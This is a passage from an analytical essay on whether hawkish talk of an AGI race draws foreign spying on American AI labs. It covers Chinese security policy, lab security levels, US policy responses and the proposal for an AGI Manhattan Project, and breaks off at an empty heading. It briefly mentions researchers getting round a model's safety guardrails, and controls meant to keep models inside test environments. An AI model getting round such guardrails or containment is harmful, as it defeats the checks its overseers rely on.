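Official language in 2026 is much more urgent. In January Xi told the Politburo that China must "adopt extraordinary measures" to obtain core technologies in priority sectors, according to Buckley and Barnes's *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*. (The title refers to American allegations, which China rejects, that Chinese intelligence spied on the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia.) The phrase resembles textbook descriptions of securitization. In September Chen Yixin, who heads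 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, published an article on AI in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security* quotes him calling AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* quotes his conclusion that whoever masters AI will have "grasped the pulse of the times".

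Yet this is still mostly the weaker belief, expressed in strong terms. Chen listed six kinds of risk, starting with threats to political and ideological security, and did not mention human extinction or the need to slow down. Xi's extraordinary measures were for "core technologies", of which advanced chips are the most pressing. Neither man said, in the remarks quoted here, that the first state to reach AGI wins. Judging by the public evidence, China's leaders probably do not base their plans on AGI being decisive, though the case for this was stronger in 2025 than it is now.

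### What American talk could still change

If Beijing is unconvinced about AGI, American speakers could in principle convince it. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* is unusual in making this point directly. It argues that a Chinese leader who accepted the American labs' claim that falling behind means permanent subjugation would logically try to catch up or to stop AI development altogether. In terms of the spy's choice, accepting that claim would raise *V*, the value of the stolen material, far more than another speech about AI and economic growth could.

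But a foreign audience can also discount what it hears. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that called for slower progress and described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger. *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper affiliated with the Communist Party, replied that commercial interests motivated him, according to Antena 3's *Amenință direct securitatea noastră*, a Romanian summary of a *Financial Times* report. A newspaper's polemic does not show what Xi thinks, but it does show how a Chinese reader can attribute American talk of AGI to commercial interests without believing it.

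Chen drew another lesson from the American habit of calling AI a national security matter. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports his warning that countries with an advantage in AI may invoke national security to justify technology controls and monopolize industry standards. He could take a hawkish speech as a sign that the speaker was about to deny China something, whether or not he believed the speaker's claims about AGI.

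Such denial seems to have affected Chinese intelligence priorities. Foreign security officials told Buckley and Barnes that the Ministry of State Security had made it a priority to acquire advanced chips and gather intelligence about them. They said a working team that reports directly to Chen leads the effort, which has run for at least two years and includes helping Chinese companies smuggle chips. The officials spoke anonymously and work for governments with an interest in the story, but an article Chen wrote in a party journal in April 2026 supports part of their account. In it he wrote about "chokeholds" in technologies that China could not get by "asking, buying or pleading". Alex Joske, who studies the Chinese security services, reads this as a signal that the ministry is making AI competition with the United States a long-term top priority.

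This is unusually direct evidence of a collection priority, and it fits a response to American export controls much better than a response to American rhetoric. The United States began restricting sales of Nvidia's advanced chips in late 2022, and the ministry calls its task "counter-blockade" work. Speeches helped justify the controls in Washington, so they may have contributed indirectly. However, the reported campaign concerns chips, and it does not show that model weights or algorithmic secrets also became higher priorities.

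New models also seem to have impressed Beijing more than arguments did. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, although Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China. This agrees with Singer and Sheehan's finding that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles with China's view of its relative capabilities. If so, talk of AGI may have its largest effect just after a model release makes it sound credible, when its effect is also hardest to separate from the model's.

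### Keeping researchers at home

China has meanwhile been protecting its own AI industry. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, for fear of data leaks, technology theft and talent poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 some leading staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story that relies on unnamed sources, reports that Beijing had long restricted nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, but was now choosing individuals in private firms by their importance to the country as well as by their rank or employer.

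In September, Bloomberg's sources said that China had extended its travel curbs further, to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) says that these relatives must get approval even for short trips, though it is unclear how many families the rule covers. New regulations on exit bans took effect on 15 September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that they cover people whom the state considers a danger to its "industrial or technological security". At the time, each government was accusing the other of stealing the capabilities of its AI models.

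Fear of foreign spying is only one plausible reason for these rules. China also wants to keep talented people and companies from leaving for good. The American company Meta bought Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered the purchase undone and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. Bloomberg's sources said the travel curbs were not necessarily a response to that deal.

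The curbs probably give some protection against recruitment. An American case officer can approach a Chinese engineer more easily at a conference in Singapore than in Hangzhou, so fewer trips mean a lower *p*. The government could also impose the rules by notifying the people concerned, without first persuading a legislature, which helps keep the defence lag short. But an ambitious engineer who expects to be put on the list may emigrate first. Zeng's 2021 warning about an inward turn looks fairly prescient here.

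The Ministry of State Security has supplemented the rules with public warnings. Global Times' *Foreign spy agencies target China's core sectors, rare earths and AI* reports a May 2026 notice that accused foreign services of spying on strategic industries, including semiconductors and AI, through phishing, purchases on the dark web and the recruitment of insiders. In June the ministry warned about "AI relay platforms", services that resell access to Chinese and foreign models. Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks* describes the ministry's concern that these platforms could send user data abroad or install malicious code, risks that have little to do with theft from labs.

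The ministry's general warnings probably could not tell American services what is worth stealing, because American analysts already know that Chinese AI is valuable. The May notice also included a complaint that staff in some sensitive units put convenience ahead of security. In principle this reveals a weakness, but the notice named no unit, so a spy could do little with it.

The travel list is potentially more revealing. A copy would show whom the Chinese state considers most important to its AI industry, and a foreign intelligence service might work out parts of the list without a copy. If a well-known researcher stopped appearing at conferences abroad, and then his wife stopped travelling too, an American officer could infer that he was on the list, much as Flyorov drew his conclusion from the missing physics papers. The inference would be weaker than Flyorov's, since people miss conferences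 for many reasons.

American intelligence services would probably want somewhat different things from Chinese labs than Chinese services want from American ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so nobody has to steal those. Unreleased models and information about training methods, chip supplies and military work would be more useful. Carlos Perez, a security analyst interviewed in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, says outsiders have limited visibility into Chinese models that are not public.

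American interest in Chinese AI was well established before the 2026 restrictions became known. The US intelligence community's annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and said that it aimed to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. Such an assessment shows what analysts consider important, but not what their governments have ordered spies to collect. The May notice alleges such spying but names no agency, lab or case. No American order to collect intelligence on Chinese labs is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether China's precautions made DeepSeek or Alibaba a higher priority for any intelligence agency.

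## Warnings meant to make AI labs more secure, 2024 to 2026

Hawkish framing is easiest to defend when it is meant to prevent theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner criticized OpenAI's security in an internal memo before the company fired him in 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that predicted AGI within a few years and a contest over it between the United States and China. He expected foreign spying on AI labs to grow enormously and wanted the labs to be ready before it did.

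### Why Aschenbrenner wanted labs to start early

Aschenbrenner wanted labs to protect their model weights, but he thought protecting algorithmic secrets was even more urgent. He estimated that better methods make training about 3.2 times more efficient each year (half an order of magnitude). At that rate, two years of unpublished methods are equivalent to having ten times as many chips, and four years to having a hundred times as many. By comparison, he thought American export controls raise Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold.

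He then predicts that once governments understand what AGI would be worth, AI will become "the #1 priority of every intelligence agency in the world", and China may commit billions of dollars, thousands of people and even special forces to getting inside American labs. In 2024 he did not think this had happened. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning it was not yet convinced that AGI was coming and would be decisive. His whole plan depends on China not being convinced yet, because labs then only have to stay ahead of the effort China is actually making.

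The plan is urgent because defences take so long to build. Aschenbrenner thought that protecting weights against a leading state would require new hardware, redesigned data centres and repeated testing, probably over many years. If AGI is three or four years away, labs have to begin before the threat is obvious. He thought algorithmic secrets needed protection even sooner, since labs were already inventing the methods he expected AGI to need. Without better security, he wrote, labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether he was right, because someone can steal a method without leaving a trace.

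Aschenbrenner did not expect companies to solve the problem alone. A lab that accepts 10% slower research in return for better security loses ground to its American competitors, even if the country would gain from every lab doing the same. A security specialist told him that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. He concluded that only something like a government project would reduce that chance below 10%.

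Aschenbrenner's main historical precedent is awkward for a public campaign because it involved private appeals between physicists. In 1940 Leo Szilard urged Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. Walther Bothe then made a mistaken measurement of graphite in Germany, and the German project, with no published figure to correct him, turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner instead published his warning online, including the claim that anyone could pick up AI secrets at a San Francisco party or by looking through office windows.

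A foreign intelligence service would hardly have needed Aschenbrenner to suggest the party. He also reported that Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, had rated itself at the lowest level of its own scale, but DeepMind had already published that rating. His general message that the labs were easy to rob is more troubling, because al-Zawahiri remembered a similar message about germ weapons. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that rivals will recognize the value of AGI whatever he writes. If so, his warning did little harm, but if it helped convince them, it left less time to build the defences he wanted.

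### The claim that every lab is penetrated

Aschenbrenner mostly warned of what China would do, but in April 2025 *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) claimed that all of America's leading labs were already "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. Jeremie and Edouard Harris's firm, Gladstone AI, had investigated for a year and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and data centre builders.

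Some of their evidence comes from insiders, who had told them during an earlier investigation that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of its work. Outsiders cannot check these accounts because the insiders are anonymous, and the published version blacks out the name of a lab that a former defence official considered badly compromised. It is also unclear whether the insiders who described thefts had seen direct evidence, such as an incident report, or had only heard talk within their labs.

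The report also cites public cases in which a former Google engineer took AI trade secrets to benefit Chinese firms, Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' encrypted data, and other hackers targeted OpenAI staff. These cases show strong Chinese interest and some serious failures of American security. But none involved the theft of a leading model's weights, and they are far from enough to show that every lab has a spy or an intruder inside.

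The remaining argument is that China has had opportunities to spy on the labs. Labs rely on Chinese-made components, and they employ people whose relatives or money in China could expose them to pressure. Because the labs' work is so valuable, it would be surprising if a capable intelligence service had penetrated none of them. It is reasonable to think that China has penetrated some labs, but the public evidence is not enough to justify "all" or "almost certainly".

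Repetition has made the evidence look stronger than it is. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who compared the labs' security to Swiss cheese and said it was his "own assumption" that China downloaded their research every night. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) repeats the Swiss cheese line as a description of the labs and follows it with Gladstone's findings. Andreessen was guessing, but someone who reads Aschenbrenner, Arnold and Gladstone will find what look like several confident warnings.

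Besides defensive measures, Harris and Harris recommend tying an American superintelligence project to offensive counterintelligence that disrupts similar projects abroad, and they say that superintelligence could give the United States a permanent advantage. A Chinese official who read this would have reason to find out how far the Americans had got, even if he had no wish to copy their models. The report was meant to protect the labs, but it gives a rival both motives for spying described earlier, greed and fear.

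### How far a lab would have to go

In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting AI models, based on the attackers each should stop. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes SL1 as protection against hobbyists and scattershot attacks. It says SL5 has to withstand the world's best cyber-espionage organizations, which have upwards of 1,000 people and can spend years on one operation. In RAND's scheme, SL4 should stop routine operations by leading state services, while SL5 should stop top-priority operations by the very best of them.

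Whether a lab needs SL4 or SL5 depends partly on how highly a foreign government ranks it as a target. A lab that is safe enough at SL4 could become unsafe without changing anything if a government moved it up its list of targets. If hawkish framing makes a lab a higher priority for foreign spies, it also raises the level of protection the lab needs.

A lab at SL5 has to expect several kinds of attack at once. Hackers may attack the network while case officers recruit staff, and others may tamper with hardware before delivery or measure a data centre's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the models inside. The lab would need guarded buildings, computers with no outside connection, components from suppliers it had checked, and thorough vetting of anyone who could reach the weights.

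Aschenbrenner proposes that all research staff work in a SCIF, the kind of sealed facility that American agencies use for classified material. The RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers that SL5 does not require this, since most work in a lab does not need direct access to a leading model's full weights. The two disagree partly about what needs protecting. Securing the weights does not stop a researcher from revealing a training method in conversation. Aschenbrenner argues that a lab could closely vet and monitor the people who know such methods, because only a few dozen need the details of any one breakthrough.

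According to Nevo, nobody yet has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that an attacker cannot extract its weights. Labs make their money by selling access to their models over the internet, so a company that took SL5 literally might have to keep its best model off the market.

### What Washington did

President Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI in October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner's essays. It made it US policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services and required officials to review the country's intelligence priorities with that in mind. An executive order had commissioned the memorandum a year earlier, so Aschenbrenner can't have caused it, though he might have influenced its contents. The memorandum gave instructions to agencies but imposed no security standard on labs. President Trump revoked that executive order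 in January 2025 and has since issued his own security memorandum, so Biden's probably has little effect today, whether or not it is formally still in force.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly asked for help against foreign spying. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reports that he thought foreign services had probably already obtained some sensitive information, and that the secrets they wanted might be only a few lines of code. Anthropic said it had recently proposed that the labs work more closely with American and allied intelligence agencies. Amodei also favours strict limits on chip exports to China, which would help American labs, so he had both a commercial and a security reason to raise the alarm.

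In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies help developers guard against hackers and disloyal insiders. This was close to what Anthropic had asked for, but it did not oblige labs to do anything. Arnold, a political scientist, criticized the plan for its light touch and argued that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. He supported the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill whose immediate product would be a security playbook for highly sensitive AI systems, written by the National Security Agency.

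In June 2026 the government took further steps, all voluntary for AI companies. An executive order of 2 June created a framework for developers to work with agencies on national security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release, according to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026). Within days Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies secure their most advanced models, including by vetting staff, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). There is no public record of how many labs have accepted this help or what they have received.

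Of these measures, the June memorandum is the most likely to have resulted from the warnings, because it offers roughly what Anthropic had requested 15 months earlier. But in the meantime, Anthropic's Mythos models had shown how good AI was becoming at hacking, which may have influenced officials more than any essay did.

Congress has mostly held hearings and introduced bills. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) describes a June hearing at which some witnesses said that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing and others cautioned against broad anti-China measures. In September, according to Mills, members introduced an American AI Security Act that would make some requirements mandatory. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties responded to the Nvidia allegations that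 autumn by trying to attach restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Those restrictions might slow Chinese labs, but they would not protect an American lab's weights.

So by late 2026, more than two years after Aschenbrenner's warning, none of these federal measures required a lab to meet a particular security level. The government had accepted that AI was a security matter and that labs needed protection, but it would not make that protection mandatory. Trump's own version of hawkish framing may be part of the reason. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* quotes his frequent remark that "Whoever wins AI, wins", which he uses to argue against regulation. NDTV objects that developing AI faster without better counter-espionage only gives spies more to steal.

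### What the labs did

Harris and Harris acknowledge that most leading American labs improved their security "somewhat" after Gladstone published an earlier report in March 2024. The report may have helped, but a security manager would probably have found the arrest of the Google engineer, which the attorney general announced the same month, more persuasive. The engineer had avoided detection by pasting source code into Apple's Notes app and converting the notes to PDFs.

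When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to model weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The limit gives defenders more time to notice a thief copying a very large file. Because these controls were in use, they are better evidence of protection than any of the government's documents. However, Anthropic had committed to this kind of security in a 2023 policy, before Aschenbrenner wrote, and it introduced the controls because it could not rule out that the new model would help someone make biological or similar weapons. The controls were aimed mainly at attackers without a state's resources.

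In August 2026 Anthropic moved staff to security, reliability and privacy work after incidents involving its own models. Any improvement in lab security that year could well have come from labs' worries about their own models rather than from warnings about China. Controls that keep a model inside its test environment can also hinder an intruder, and Aschenbrenner himself called security the first line of defence against uncontrolled AI.

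The labs' defences still looked weak in the autumn. In *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets*, Hayes relays reports that friendly hackers got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in 72 hours and that the founders of a start-up broke into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The article is second-hand and the details may be wrong, but if the Anthropic report is true, the company was a long way from SL5. The article also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, as saying that "We are not able to adequately secure AI developments".

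On 30 September, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used for briefings with government officials. Nine days later, federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan. L.A. Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that he is a Saudi national charged with illegally intercepting conversations, and that his lawyer denies any foreign plot. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

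Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case underlined why winning the "super intelligence race" was a national security matter. The incident prompted this hawkish statement.

### Coxon's 90 per cent

Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that both companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself. In October he told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David that he was 90% sure China already had spies in both companies. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), he said that staff talked about this, sometimes as a joke, but that it was serious. He accused nobody by name and said he did not want a witch hunt.

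聯合新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告* notes that Coxon offered no evidence. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, called the statement irresponsible. His quoted remarks criticize Coxon for making the statement, but do not show that the labs are free of spies. Coxon's former jobs make him worth listening to on how labs operate, but give him no obvious way of knowing who works for the Ministry of State Security.

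The figure is less startling than it sounds. If each of *n* employees independently has a small chance *q* of being a spy, the chance that a lab has at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a lab had 2,300 employees and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a spy (both numbers are invented), the chance of at least one spy would be about 90%. The lab would have two or three spies on average, and nearly 2,300 innocent employees. Coxon could well be right about the labs, but his claim would still give almost no reason to suspect any particular person.

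Coxon was more informative about vetting, saying that the companies did no background checks on staff working on what might be a superweapon. Aschenbrenner had said almost the same in 2024, so if Coxon was right, the companies still lacked one of the cheaper defences after two years of warnings. OpenAI says its security programme does cover insider threats. A foreign intelligence service that already had people inside the companies would learn nothing from Coxon's claim, but one that had hesitated to try might conclude that getting someone hired was easier than it had thought.

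### The cost of suspicion

American labs depend heavily on people born or educated abroad. Just Security cites an estimate that they made up roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States as of July 2023. Reports on Coxon's interview gave another figure, 38%, from the think tank MacroPolo. According to Antena 3, this is the share of top AI specialists working in the United States who come from China, slightly more than the 37% who are American. Just Security describes it as the share of researchers at leading AI conferences who took their first degree in China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how many Chinese citizens they employ, so neither version includes that number.

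A ban based on nationality would therefore be damaging, and it would exclude many people for each spy it caught. Suppose 38% of the imaginary lab's staff came from China and every spy was among them. Only about one in 380 of them would be a spy. The ban would also miss any spies of other nationalities, including Americans spying for money.

Coxon thinks the United States will probably adopt such a ban, which he called a little sad because the people affected were his friends. The country came close to something broader on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Mills says it had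 imposed them after researchers found a way round the models' safety guardrails, which is a different problem from espionage. But Just Security notes that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American labs from the leading models, until the industry objected.

Mistaken suspicion also harms the people suspected. *The US Government Has a Track Record of Falsely Accusing People* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the case of Anming Hu, a Chinese-Canadian scientist at the University of Tennessee. The FBI followed him for nearly two years, and the university fired him in 2020 before any court had heard the case. He was eventually cleared of all six charges and got a university post back in 2022. A Chinese researcher choosing between San Francisco and Hangzhou would have reason to consider this.

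Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, which favours a restrained American foreign policy, calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm" because it would shrink American research and push talented people elsewhere, including into China's effort to become self-sufficient. China runs recruitment programmes for leading scientists. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that the Chinese company ByteDance had emailed nearly everyone credited on a Google paper about its Gemini model to offer them senior jobs. An engineer who felt unwelcome and accepted such an offer would take with them years of unpublished methods they remembered, without a spy having recruited them.

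Labs could instead vet people according to what they can access. Just Security proposes simple checks for most employees, a closer look at the foreign contacts of those who use unreleased models, and the strictest vetting for the few who could move raw weights. This matches Nevo's point that SL5 need not apply to the whole company. It would still affect Chinese citizens most, since American arms-export rules set a policy of refusing them licences for military technical data, and labs might have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests.

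Californian law requires an employer that commissions an outside investigation of an employee's background to disclose it, get written permission and let the employee request a copy of the report. A witness from a group that works against economic espionage told the Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because they don't want to give a suspected spy the report on him. If intelligence agencies did these checks, as the June memorandum would allow, they could keep the report and send the lab only a recommendation. The employee would then have little chance to correct a mistake like the one that led to Hu losing his job.

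## The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project and the policy that followed

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that the American government would eventually run its own AGI project. Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on relations with China, asked Congress to start one. The proposal was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (2024) calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

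### What the commission asked for

The commission wanted Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally appropriates money one year at a time, and a company is unlikely to build a power station if the funding might end the next year.

It also wanted the defence secretary to give a "DX rating" to items needed for AI development. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* explains that this rating marks programmes of the highest national priority, though its headline wrongly attributes the push to Congress. A supplier must fill a DX-rated order before lower-rated and ordinary commercial ones, so a maker of chips or electrical transformers might have to make other customers wait.

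The project's goal was unclear. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, but added in the same sentence that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that equalled people would meet only the first half of this definition, so Congress couldn't have told when the project had succeeded.

The recommendation is hawkish, but it is an incomplete securitizing move by the 1998 definition because it proposes exceptional measures without naming a threat to anyone's survival, though the phrase "Manhattan Project" suggests one.

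It also contains nothing about protecting the project from spies. The closest it comes is the fifth recommendation, which would bar investors based in China from board seats and inside information at American start-ups in strategic technologies, partly to reduce corporate espionage. That would block one way of spying on a young AI company but do little about hackers or disloyal staff at a large lab.

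### How Washington received it

Congress created the commission in October 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for national security and to recommend laws and other measures, according to USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The commission can only advise, so it cannot fund an AGI project or order anyone else to fund one.

People in Washington do read the commission's reports, though. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a policy commentator's newsletter published the week of the 2024 report, describes the commission as well respected and jokes that its first recommendation made every AI policy researcher's phone light up at once. *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024) says the commissioners approved the report unanimously. A foreign analyst therefore could not dismiss the proposal as one senator's enthusiasm.

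But Cleveland did not mention AGI when she presented the report. She talked about toxic paint on toys and fentanyl in parcels, and listed AI with semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology as areas where China was investing. Fang (2024) reports in *Bipartisan Panel Urges Congress to Revoke China’s Trade Privileges* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, responded the same day that Congress would "continue to use the conclusions & recommendations" of the commission. He did not mention AGI either. In Roe's terms, Johnson had reached the stage of identification, since he called China an urgent threat, but his general praise for the report fell far short of mobilization behind its most expensive idea. There is no public sign that Congress has come close to creating the programme.

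### Was China racing?

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. The report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely also found basic mistakes. The report mentions a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3" and calls OpenAI, a company, a model.

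Lovely compared the commission's warning to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials claimed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The claim helped to justify a large military build-up, but later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four such missiles and the Americans had dozens.

The technical mistakes suggest that nobody who knew much about AI checked the draft, but they have no bearing on what China intended. Lovely's evidence about Chinese intentions was also limited. He relied partly on the State Council's 2017 plan, whose target for the size of China's AI industry looked like ordinary industrial growth. That plan is a poor guide to what Xi privately wanted seven years later. Lovely did not claim to know that China wasn't racing. His best point is that a commission set up to study China, and eager to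 show that China was racing, published no evidence for it. The commissioners may have had classified evidence, but what has emerged since mostly supports Lovely, because Chinese policy continued to favour spreading AI through the economy.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios after DeepSeek's success that the United States should assume it could be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, rather than wait for its intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than they had thought. His argument didn't depend on China racing to build AGI. On the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, worried more about complacency than about light regulation.

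Kuiken was in effect arguing for insurance, and people reasonably insure against things they can't prove will happen. But an American race to AGI might cause the Chinese race it is meant to insure against, and Kuiken's published answers don't address this.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised it in a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race. They argued that such talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it discourages careful discussion and cooperation and may start a real race. Competitors would then be tempted to neglect safety, and the winner could gain too much power. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it on intelligence services. But it suggests an early role for spies, because a government that suddenly fears falling behind can reassign a team of hackers in weeks, while data centres take years to build.

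### What Beijing could learn from the recommendation

The commission knows how much a government can reveal in public documents. In the same 2024 report, it asked for a permanent archive of parts of the Chinese internet, because foreign analysts had learned a good deal about China's military, diplomatic and economic strategy from open documents, some of which were disappearing. Chinese analysts can read American commission reports in the same way.

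Chinese analysts would have learned from the proposal that a unanimous, bipartisan commission now wanted the US government to pay for AGI, and had sketched the contracts and priority rating it would use. They would have found little news about AGI itself, since American companies had been advertising their pursuit of it for years. Because the commission could only advise, the analysts would next want to know whether anyone who controlled funding agreed. An intelligence service would look for the answer in the email of congressional staff, officials and policy experts. AI labs would be a worse place to look, at least until government funding arrived.

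China Daily (2024), a state newspaper, covered the report nine days after it came out. It quoted Anthony Moretti, an American communications professor, who said the United States "looks like it's on the defensive", though his remark was about American policy towards China in general. Because an English-language state newspaper chooses quotations for foreign readers, the article is better evidence of how China wanted to present the report than of what its officials concluded.

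The best available account of intelligence tasking is still Buckley and Barnes's report on the Ministry of State Security's chip campaign, which their sources say began around the time of the recommendation or earlier. Neither that campaign nor the newspaper article shows that AI labs became a higher collection priority after November 2024.

The commission's technology proposals a year later were rather different. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes a plan to rent advanced chips to Chinese customers through the cloud instead of selling them, and a national goal called "Quantum First". The commission presumed that China was actively racing to build quantum computers that could break codes, and was probably hiding its most advanced work. This puts Kuiken's reasoning about surprise into an official text. It is hard to see what evidence could count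 against the presumption, because the US would also find no Chinese project if China had hidden it well.

The eighth recommendation of 2025, on advanced technology competition with China, consists only of a reference to a classified annex. A Chinese analyst might interpret this the way Flyorov interpreted the physics journals, since the commissioners had discussed an AGI race openly in 2024 and now had a technology recommendation they would not publish. But the reference does not reveal whether the annex concerns AI. If anyone was tempted to spy because of it, the natural targets would have been the commission and the committees that received the annex.

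### Would an Apollo programme alarm China less?

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept that the United States needs to lead in AGI but think the commission chose the wrong model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They prefer the Apollo programme as a model. Each project cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year, a share that would now be roughly $100 billion. But the Manhattan Project was secret, military and devoted to one weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many uses.

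Part of their case is that a secret AGI project could make Americans distrust AI, as happened with nuclear power. They blame nuclear power's association with the bomb for much of the fear that slowed its adoption in the United States, where they count 11 deaths from nuclear power in 70 years.

They also doubt that the United States would win a contest of very large construction projects, because China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding electricity generation far faster than America. They reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence would bring victory, and think it would be valuable across many fields, so the country that applied it best would benefit most. Their programme would therefore pay for education, civilian uses, new lines of research, safety work, data and power stations, and use diplomacy to avoid escalation with China. They warn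 that the Manhattan label could set off the militarized race that the United States wants to avoid.

The Apollo label would probably reduce one motive for spying. A Chinese leader who heard that America was building a civilian technology in public would have less reason to fear a sudden attack than one who heard that it was building the next atomic bomb. The label would do less to reduce the other motive, which is wanting the technology. Chessen and Martell still want an enormous national effort and write about "AI dominance", so a rival could conclude just as easily from their proposal that the technology is worth having.

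Apollo is also a less reassuring precedent than they suggest, because it was a race against the Soviet Union, which ran a secret lunar programme of its own. Kuiken mentioned Apollo and the Manhattan Project together as examples of the government contracting with industry, so he, at least, didn't think the choice of analogy mattered much.

How open a programme is may affect spying more than what it is called. An Apollo-style programme that published its research would leave foreign spies less to steal, partly because it would already have given the results away. Chessen and Martell accept some of this disclosure because they think that trying to lock up knowledge of AGI will probably fail and would slow American progress. They make an exception for trained models, which they expected to cost as much as $100 billion each by 2027 and would want protected from theft. A programme could therefore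 publish its methods while guarding its model weights, but a lab that agreed with Aschenbrenner about algorithmic secrets would think that publishing the methods gave away too much.

### The Genesis Mission and the nuclear laboratories

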